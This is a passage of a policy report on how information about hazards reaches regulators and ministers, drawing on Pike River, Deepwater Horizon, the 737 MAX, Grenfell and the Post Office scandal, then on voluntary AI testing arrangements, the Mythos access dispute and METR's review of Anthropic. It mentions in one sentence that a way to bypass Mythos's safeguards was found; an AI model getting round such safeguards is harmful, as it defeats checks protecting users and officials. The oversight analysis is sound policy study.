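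Pike obtained its permit although it had never run an underground coal mine, and nobody scrutinised its initial plans for health and safety. By 2010 the Department of Labour had two mining inspectors for the whole country, who also covered quarries. According to the *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, the inspectors relied mainly on physical visits. They had no training in auditing a company's safety systems or analysing trends in its data. They preferred to negotiate agreements with mining companies rather than use their full range of legal powers, and department policy encouraged this.

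The kind of persuasion Ayres and Braithwaite recommend needs a credible threat behind it, but the two inspectors rarely went beyond negotiation, so they could not make one. They also had few ways to check whether a company that agreed to improve had done so.

In February 2010, nine months before the explosion, an internal steering group warned the department's senior managers that the inspectorate lacked capacity and that there could be another mining disaster. The group asked for a third inspector, and the department refused. The department did not mention these concerns in its annual reports to Parliament.

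The commission recommended clear and comprehensive duties to notify the regulator of incidents, especially those that could have caused serious harm. It also wanted inspectors to assess a mine's plans for its main hazards before work began. To get information past senior management, it recommended that a company that turned down a safety proposal from its mine manager be required to send the regulator the proposal and its reply. Under such a rule, OceanGate would have had to send the Coast Guard its director's list of 26 problems.

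Better reporting alone probably would not have been enough. The 48 methane reports came to about one a day from a single mine, and two inspectors with no training in trend analysis might have missed their significance. The commission therefore also called for a new agency dedicated to health and safety, which New Zealand set up in 2013. That year the head of the ministry that had absorbed the Department of Labour accepted that its performance "was not acceptable", according to Engineering News' *Pike River report assigns no blame*.

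### Deepwater Horizon: the reports that government decided not to require

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven crew members died, according to the *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011). Graham and Reilly co-chaired the presidential commission on the disaster. The commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, its cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner Transocean. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* quotes the commission's conclusion that the blowout "could have been prevented".

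The most important warning came hours before the explosion, when workers ran a pressure test to check that cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. The readings showed that it was not, but BP's supervisors and the rig's crew explained them away. Four days earlier, the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved BP's procedure for temporarily closing the well. Its rules did not require this kind of test or include guidance on interpreting one.

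A duty to report a failed test would not have helped, because the people on the rig thought the well had passed. They might have decided differently if the law had required a clear standard for passing, or if they had needed an independent engineer's agreement before continuing.

The regulator had tried to learn more about the industry's everyday failures. In 2003 it proposed that operators report every unintentional release of gas, because even a small leak can cause an explosion. An industry association objected that this would be too burdensome and would not improve safety. The regulator disagreed, but the White House budget office sided with the industry. The final rule, issued in 2006, covered only gas releases that led to a shutdown of equipment or a process.

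More reports of gas leaks might have shown which operators had trouble controlling gas, and so where to send inspectors, though they would not have revealed that the cement at Macondo had failed. They might also have countered the industry's "false sense of security", which the commission's chairs attributed to the lack of earlier major incidents, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The Pike River commission made a related point about New Zealand, where the government had relied on injury rates. These can be low at a site close to a catastrophe, because slips and falls have different causes from explosions.

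In this case the government did not receive the information. Its own safety regulator had asked for a rule to collect it, but another part of government weakened the rule. The Minerals Management Service also collected revenue from oil leases and production. The commission thought this gave the agency a reason to promote drilling, which conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe. The commission recommended an independent safety agency and more detailed reporting of incidents and near misses.

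### The 737 MAX: a fact that reached some of the regulator's staff

The larger engines on Boeing's 737 MAX made it handle differently from earlier 737s. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down, without any command from the pilots, when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

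Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a system for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots needed did not. The training staff agreed to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training staff. A jury later acquitted the only pilot to stand trial.

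Unlike OceanGate, Boeing operated within the regulatory system and already had to show the FAA that its aircraft was safe. But the FAA had delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees, and the agency received information in pieces that different teams examined separately. An engineer who had read the original description had no particular reason to ask whether it was still accurate.

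Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that added a subsection to *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447* requiring makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information. This includes the workings and possible failures of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Manufacturers must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The duty applies even where the FAA has delegated its checks to the company.

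The drafters wrote the duty with MCAS in mind, and it fits that system closely. The requirement to report changes is probably the most useful part, because Boeing's original description was accurate when the company gave it. If the FAA receives one complete and current description, it can also circulate it to every team that needs it, although the duty on Boeing does not guarantee that it will.

Congress also allowed for voluntary reporting. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA may not publicly release safety information that companies submit voluntarily. As with NASA's scheme for pilots, confidentiality removes one reason not to report problems.

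The earlier lack of this duty does less to explain the second crash, because by then the FAA had the basic facts. After the first crash, it knew that MCAS could respond to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. It ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which it may have expected to arrive in time. In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

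### Not knowing and not acting

All four disasters involved both kinds of failure.

| Case | What the responsible regulator lacked | What officials knew and did not act on, or not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | The crack in the first hull and the sensor data from the second | A former director's safety complaint, which OSHA held |
| Pike River | Probably, how often methane reached dangerous levels | Warnings that the inspectorate was too small |
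| Deepwater Horizon | The failed pressure test, and a full record of gas leaks across the industry | The regulator's own case for wider reporting |
| 737 MAX | For key FAA staff, the extension of MCAS | After the first crash, the risk of another |

A disclosure duty on companies can help only with the facts in the middle column. The strongest cases are the crack in Titan's first hull and the changes to MCAS. In both, people at the company understood the fact well before anyone died, so regulators would have had time to respond, and the fact was specific enough for a law to describe. The methane readings at Pike River meet the same conditions if someone at the regulator could have interpreted them correctly.

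The Deepwater Horizon pressure test and the data from Titan's second hull are different because the companies misread their own evidence. Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that a firm either has information about its risk or does not. These firms had measurements from which someone more competent or less eager to continue would have recognized the danger. Requiring them to hand over those measurements would have been more useful than requiring them to report their conclusions, which were mistaken, but only if the regulator had people able to interpret the data.

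One government office may know a fact that another does not, even within the same agency. OSHA had the complaint about Titan while the Coast Guard did not, and the FAA's test staff knew about a change that its training staff had not heard of. In such cases a company can truthfully say that it told the government, or that the government already knew. A disclosure duty therefore needs to name the office that must receive the information, as section 38 of the Banking Act did, and that office needs a rule about who else must see it.

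## What ministers were not told

Recent British inquiries into the Grenfell Tower fire and the Post Office's accounting software gathered detailed evidence of how facts known to officials can fail to reach the minister who answers for those officials in Parliament.

### Grenfell Tower and the fire tests

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

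The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made the panels and the insulation behind them. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from 2005 onwards showing that they burned much worse when bent into box shapes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It kept these results from customers and from the private body that certified the panels for British use. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then sold the product without mentioning the boards.

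A legal duty to send every fire test to the government would have covered Arconic's results. It might not have exposed the extra boards in the Celotex test, because the laboratory's report also left them out. But it would have shown that the same insulation had failed a similar test a few months earlier.

However, officials already knew the most important fact, that combustible cladding was dangerous. In 2001 panels with polyethylene cores "burned violently" in a large test for the government, which neither published the results nor tightened its guidance. The inquiry concluded that by 2016 the housing department was well aware of this danger and had failed to act on it.

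One relatively junior official was in day-to-day charge of the fire safety guidance. The inquiry found that he did not tell his superiors about serious risks he knew of, and that they did not supervise him properly. In 2013 a coroner had asked the government to review the guidance after a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, killed six people. Officials did not treat the request as urgent or explain clearly to the Secretary of State what it required. A House of Lords report later found that acting on the Lakanal House findings might have prevented the Grenfell fire, according to *Public inquiries*, a study for the Institute for Government, a British think tank (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025).

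Ministers were also partly responsible for what they were not told, because officials who expect a minister to reject new rules have little reason to raise a problem that only new rules would solve. Ministers were campaigning to cut regulation, and the inquiry found that the campaign so dominated the department's thinking that officials ignored or delayed even matters affecting the safety of life. When a group of MPs raised concerns about fire safety, some ministers dismissed them.

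### The Post Office at arm's length

The Post Office is state-owned, so its case is evidence about how information reaches ministers, not about how private ventures deal with regulators. From about 2000 it used accounting software called Horizon, which sometimes wrongly reported that money was missing from a branch. The Post Office demanded the supposed shortfalls from the postmasters who ran the branches, and courts convicted around 1,000 people on Horizon evidence.

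Ministers set the Post Office's strategy and left its board to run the business. The Shareholder Executive, a unit of officials with expertise in corporate governance, sat between the two until 2016, when its work passed to UK Government Investments, a company owned by the Treasury. From 2012 one of these officials was also a member of the Post Office's board. In its closing statement to the Post Office inquiry, the Department for Business and Trade defended this "arm's length" model. It argued that ministers seldom know how to run a business and might be tempted to interfere for party reasons, and that only about a hundred ministers share responsibility for 423 agencies and other public bodies.

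The model depended on the Post Office telling the truth. Stephen Lovegrove, a former head of the Shareholder Executive, told the inquiry that his unit did not seek assurances about information from public companies because doing so would have implied that it did not expect honest answers.

In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported that it had so far found no evidence of "system-wide (systemic) problems" with the Horizon software. One of its investigators later explained that this very provisional finding rested on four cases. The minister responsible, Jo Swinson, made a statement to the Commons on 9 July. Six days later the Post Office received legal advice that a key witness in its prosecutions had lost all credibility. It did not pass this advice to the department, and it kept quoting Second Sight's finding as proof that Horizon was sound.

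If the law had required the Post Office to report that advice, officials would have had good reason to doubt its assurances. But by early 2015 they already had other reasons for doubt. That February, Second Sight told a Commons committee that it had seen no evidence that the Post Office's investigators were ever prepared to consider that Horizon might be at fault. This testimony was public, but officials did not bring it to Swinson's attention.

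On 5 March officials sent Swinson a note about the Post Office's plan to "change their approach" to a mediation scheme for postmasters' complaints. In practice the Post Office was dismissing Second Sight and closing the group that oversaw the scheme. In a draft two weeks earlier, officials had asked for Swinson's approval. An official then rewrote it to ask her only to "note" the change, and the final version did not draw her attention to what the change meant. Four days after the note was sent, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, assured her in writing that a review of the convictions had found no reason to think any of them unsafe.

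Swinson's successor, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, asked the Post Office's chairman to look into Horizon again. He commissioned a barrister, Jonathan Swift, whose report strongly criticised how the Post Office had prosecuted postmasters. In March 2016 the chairman sent the minister a reassuring update without mentioning that he already had the finished report. Neville-Rolfe changed jobs that July, and officials did not tell the next minister that the review existed.

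By 2019 ministers did know that something was badly wrong. A High Court judge had ruled against the Post Office in a case brought by postmasters, and the Post Office wanted to ask him to step down. Both ministers thought this was a terrible idea and said so to the official who sat on the board. He took legal advice and left the board meeting before the decision, and the Post Office made its application. One of the ministers, Kelly Tolhurst, told the inquiry that she had no power to stop it, a problem that better information would not have solved.

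The department identified five occasions between 2014 and 2019 when the government could have done more. It suggested that better information and advice in early 2015 might have ended the scandal some five years sooner. The department is an interested party, and it also told the inquiry that it would be wrong to blame ministers for not concentrating on occasional complaints about Horizon. But the Shareholder Executive was part of the department until 2016, so in criticising the Executive's officials the department was also criticising itself, which makes the criticisms easier to believe.

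The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained the "fiction" that its data was always accurate. That volume dealt mainly with the harm to postmasters and their compensation, and he deferred the question of who was to blame.

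### When a report stops at an official's desk

Suppose news of Tarn Ammonia's jammed valve has to pass from Tarn to an inspector, from the inspector to the head of the inspectorate, from there to the department, and from the department to the minister. If an important fact survives each handover four times in five, the chance that the minister hears of it is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

A duty that Tarn always obeyed would make the first handover certain and raise the minister's chance of being told to about 51%. The duty would not help her if the inspector only filed the report. But if a second rule required the inspector to copy the most serious reports straight to the minister's office, only one doubtful handover would remain, and her chance would be 80%.

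Such a rule could not cover every report. Alan Milburn, a former minister, told the Post Office inquiry that without some filter a minister would face an "avalanche" of material. The rule therefore needs a trigger, as a duty on firms does. It might apply, for example, when a fault could kill people outside the site or when officials reject an independent expert's safety recommendation.

The minister also needs to see some of the original evidence. The Department for Business and Trade accepts that officials should have compared Second Sight's reports with the Post Office's description of them, and that the comparison would have exposed the misleading spin. If officials had been required to attach the expert's own summary to their note, Swinson could have made the comparison herself. Another committee between the Post Office and the minister would probably have achieved less. Sir Martin Donnelly,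 formerly the department's most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that extra layers of oversight without extra information can make it harder to get at the facts.

### The Hillsborough Law

The Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how contaminated blood infected thousands of British patients, had found a similar pattern. Its chairman, Sir Brian Langstaff, wrote that "Ministers took on faith what civil servants said", while the civil servants trusted what was in their files. He recommended that the government consider a statutory duty of candour, which would make senior officials accountable for the honesty and completeness of what they tell ministers.

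The government's response is the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the Sheffield football stadium where a crush killed 97 Liverpool supporters in 1989. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

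The Bill's criminal duty of candour applies to inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Public authorities and officials would have to tell an inquiry promptly if they had relevant information. Once the inquiry directed them to help, they would have to point out what was especially significant and correct any errors. Anyone who deliberately obstructed an inquiry by breaching the duty could go to prison for up to two years.

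The duty would also bind some private companies, including any with a health and safety responsibility connected to the incident. If one of Tarn's tanks leaked and killed people in the town, Tarn would have to be candid with the inquiry that followed, but the duty would not require it to tell anyone about the cracks beforehand.

It also does not seem to cover an official's everyday briefings to a minister. For daily work, the Bill requires each public authority to adopt a code of ethics that includes candour and sets out disciplinary penalties for breaches. Each authority would choose its own penalties. Civil servants already have a code that forbids them to knowingly mislead ministers or ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. That code applied to the Shareholder Executive throughout the events of 2013 to 2015, so another code may not change much unless authorities enforce it more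 strictly.

Other offences in the Bill could apply to extreme cases. One covers public officials who seriously and dishonestly mislead the public. Another, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers holders of public office who use their position in a seriously improper way to gain a benefit, which can include protecting an organisation's reputation. An official who hid a warning from a minister for that purpose might be guilty. But an inspector who left out Tarn's valve because they sincerely thought it was a minor matter would have been candid, and the minister would still not know about it.

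The Commons passed the Bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, and Lawless expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks. Disagreement over how the duty should apply to the intelligence services had already delayed the Bill, as Markson reported in *Duty of candour* (2026). The final Commons version covers those services but gives them a secure process for disclosing secret material. On 26 November the Bill was still before the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*.

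### What inquiries can and cannot prove

An inquiry can compel people to hand over drafts and emails, and then question them about what they wrote. One inquiry used these powers to find that an official had changed a request for Swinson's approval into a request that she "note" a decision.

Inquiries cannot show how often informal oversight fails, because they seldom examine cases where it worked. Suppose inquiries into ten disasters find that officials relied on informal consultation in eight of them. If officials oversee 80% of all dangerous ventures that way, informal consultation is no more common among the disasters than among dangerous ventures in general.

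Hindsight can also bias an inquiry. Donnelly told the Post Office inquiry that Swinson's statement in July 2013 had looked like a normal bit of government business, and that someone would have had to explain to officials why it was significant. Hindsight is less of a problem where someone objected at the time, as OceanGate's director of marine operations did about Titan. It is more of a problem for claims about what would otherwise have happened, such as the department's estimate that the scandal might have ended five years earlier.

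Governments often do not adopt the remedies that inquiries propose. According to McKee and colleagues, a later inquiry looked at 29 inquiries since 1994 and found that only 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations, about one in five, had been adopted. Some of the others may have been bad ideas, but the low rate means there are few chances to find out whether a proposed reporting rule works.

Slow inquiries make this worse. The Grenfell inquiry took seven years, and in that time Britain had five prime ministers and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state. The minister who receives an inquiry's report is unlikely to have commissioned it, and may have to rely on officials to explain which earlier warnings are still outstanding. The Grenfell inquiry recommended a public record of inquiries' recommendations and the government's progress on them. By December 2025 the government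 had set up a web page but still had no comprehensive list of past recommendations.

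## Voluntary arrangements between governments and AI developers since 2023

The record on frontier AI consists mostly of promises that developers made in advance and what they then let officials and outside testers see, whereas public inquiries investigate what a company told officials before a disaster. Between July 2023 and September 2026 there were five main arrangements in the United States and Britain, none of which is known to carry a legal penalty of its own.

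| Arrangement | What companies offered the government | If a company fell short |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | To test models before release and share information about managing risks | No penalty, and no system for checking |
| UK testing pledge, November 2023 | Models for UK AISI to test, including before release | No penalty |
| Agreements with CAISI and its predecessor, 2024 and 2026 | Models to test before release and, under the 2024 agreements, afterwards too | No published consequence |
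| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Models to evaluate before release, if the company agreed | No penalty for declining |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits, with the results going to the company's own board | No formal enforcement, though a consumer protection case is possible |

### Checking whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies against the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the first six places, with at least 60% each.

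The scores are based on public information, so a company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would have scored badly. The commitments were also often too vague to show what a company had to do, and the White House had set up no way to monitor the companies or report their progress to the public. Two years later, outsiders often could not tell a broken promise from one that a company had kept in private. Governments can fix some of this without passing a law. In 2024 the White House obtained separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which already had some of the features that the study recommends.

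The UK pledge should have been easier to check, because the test was whether a company had handed over a model. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after their launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand. Some of the difficulty was practical, since companies needed a secure way to share models and had to fit the tests into their release schedules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

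In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. The agreements were not public. Haven pointed out that the press release did not specify which test results would require action or what would happen if a company ignored them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted these five companies as all the major American developers, although Meta was not among them.

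CAISI's evaluations are the clearest achievement of the voluntary approach in the United States, because government staff examined unreleased models that they had no legal right to see. The total was more than 40 by that month, but it does not show how many models companies released without offering them for testing.

CAISI's position was also insecure. Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have given it permanent legal standing, and that spring the administration forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. White House officials were reportedly worried about his links to Anthropic, where he had worked. A voluntary scheme depends on the goodwill of both the government and the companies, and companies may be less frank with a body whose leadership can change so suddenly.

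### From a possible mandate to a "morally binding" accord

In early May 2026 the Trump administration was considering compulsory government review of new models, according to Tom's Hardware. The executive order of 2 June kept the review voluntary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the order lets the government evaluate the safety of models before companies deploy them. The testing framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not score companies against it as they had for the 2023 commitments.

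On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies. According to Sanger (2026), the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX AI were present when he said they would be "policing each other". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Outside auditors assess both, and an independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

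None of these layers includes a report to the government. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring had failed, the company's directors would be told under the accord, though they may already have known. Companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle, which Sanger identifies as one advance on 2023. Officials might learn something important this way, but only if an expert decided to speak up.

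Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes it, suggests that it may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, might be able to punish a company that publicly promises safeguards and then fails to provide them. But the FTC would first have to find out that the company had broken its promise. It can compel companies to hand over documents, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to do so in its investigation of AI companies, which began after a summer of security breaches. Any force the accord acquires will probably come from formal powers like these.

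The Cato Institute also notes that the accord does not specify which agency decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or what sanctions the government may impose. The institute sees an advantage in letting companies choose their own auditors, who need no government license. The experiment in Gujarat gives reason to doubt this, since auditors there reported far more honestly under rules that stopped plants from choosing and paying them.

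Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". It had therefore followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies.

### Who got to test Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including in every widely used operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it publicly because attackers could use it too. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. According to heise online's *Anthropic*, these were twelve technology companies and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access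 after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the preview version later reached about 200 organisations, including the US government.

How much officials knew about Anthropic's Mythos model depended largely on which country they worked for. American agencies were reportedly involved from the start, and quickly called in the heads of the most important banks to warn them. UK AISI tested the model and published initial results. Politico then asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about their dealings with Anthropic, and only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had been in contact with the company.

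The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said that the agency had not been able to test Mythos but that personal conversations with its developers at Anthropic had given it insight into how the model worked, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). She took Anthropic's claims very seriously and expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with security flaws. ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic* reports that she could imagine there being no unknown classic security flaws left in the medium term.

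This is good evidence for informal consultation. Within days of the announcement, the BSI had learned enough from conversations to warn the public about a danger it had no legal right to investigate. However, Anthropic had announced the danger publicly and wanted officials to understand it. Like the official who met Tarn Ammonia's director, the BSI could not check what it was told. By October, Plattner considered the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). She was criticising AI companies' lax approach to security in general and did not withdraw what she had said about the April conversations.

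The European Commission had less success with meetings. Its officials first met Anthropic about Mythos on 15 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. On 11 May a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there had been "like four or five meetings", but the Commission still had no access. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, contrasts this with OpenAI, which was already sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. Anthropic also missed a European Parliament committee meeting that month because the invitation came at short notice.

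European law was of little use to the Commission. According to heise online, the AI Act applied only to models on the EU market, and Anthropic had not put Mythos on it. Schaefer noted that the Commission had not used its power to classify Mythos as a systemic risk, but it is doubtful whether that power covered a model not for sale in the EU. The AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until August. Regnier said that the Commission would then make sure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP.

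### The American government's part in the delay

Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government had already blocked at least some of the company's attempts to give more organisations access, citing national security. In late May senior Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to press for access, and around the same time Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would get.

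On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to Mythos or to Fable, another powerful model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. The order applied to foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not verify the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it switched off both models for all customers, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Some early users kept the preview version of Mythos.

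American officials had acted after learning of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had unlocked only one of Mythos's abilities. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", even though UK AISI had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the model.

The US government later eased the restrictions. On 10 September, almost five months after the first meeting, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain had received early access to the previous version, but UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

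Some analysts think Europe was partly to blame. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while UK AISI had a proven record, so Anthropic may have been trying to limit leaks. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that Europe lacks a secure facility for testing such models and that Anthropic may have made a rational calculation. But Europe's weaknesses did not make access impossible. OpenAI gave ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before Anthropic provided Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

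It is hard to tell whether the AI Office's new powers helped ENISA get access. ENISA got it 39 days after the powers took effect, which fits the theory that companies cooperate more readily when a regulator can compel them. But the US government had also relaxed its order by then, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement".

The Commission was trying to get the model itself, which is more than a disclosure duty would normally provide. If European law had required Anthropic to send a summary of its own test results, the Commission could have learned in April roughly what Mythos could do. American officials might also have objected less to a confidential summary than to sharing a working hacking tool. But a summary would not have let ENISA look for flaws in European software, which was one reason the Commission wanted Mythos.

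### What METR found inside Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had deeper access to AI companies than most governments have. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they let it use their models for free. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

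METR has also criticised companies that gave it access. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much more access that summer, letting its staff see internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interview employees. From 12 August to 29 October, they studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Governments have reason to want this information, because dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly accelerates AI development.

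METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the acceleration probably came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but METR was very uncertain about this number. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's progress.

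One of METR's estimates gives a rough idea of the information gap between Anthropic and outsiders. Using Anthropic's index of test scores, METR calculated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. This was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but outsiders could not have calculated the higher figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

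METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low. But it also called an overall gain above 2 "plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

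The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but equally consistent with an acceleration of 1.3. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A minister who read only that version would have had no reason to think the company was close to doubling its pace. Officials in the Post Office case would also have been better informed if they had compared an original report with the company's account of it.

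### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose that the company had done so, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces, in German, METR's statement that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

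Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a government body that can keep it secret. Kolt and colleagues made the same distinction when they proposed that developers share details of training runs only with government. METR has no power to regulate anyone, and its arrangement with Anthropic did not require either of them to give officials the unredacted version. Unless Anthropic briefed them separately, officials responsible for AI safety learned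 only what was made public.

METR probably learned more than a reporting law would have revealed. A statute could require a company to report an estimate of how much AI is accelerating its research, but Anthropic's own researchers were unsure of the answer. METR spent 11 weeks examining different kinds of data and could ask staff what they meant. Coglianese and colleagues expected this advantage from a cooperative source.

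### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

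Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The public accounts are not enough to determine who is right. A developer needs rules about what its staff may tell outsiders, particularly when a tester has access to its security systems.

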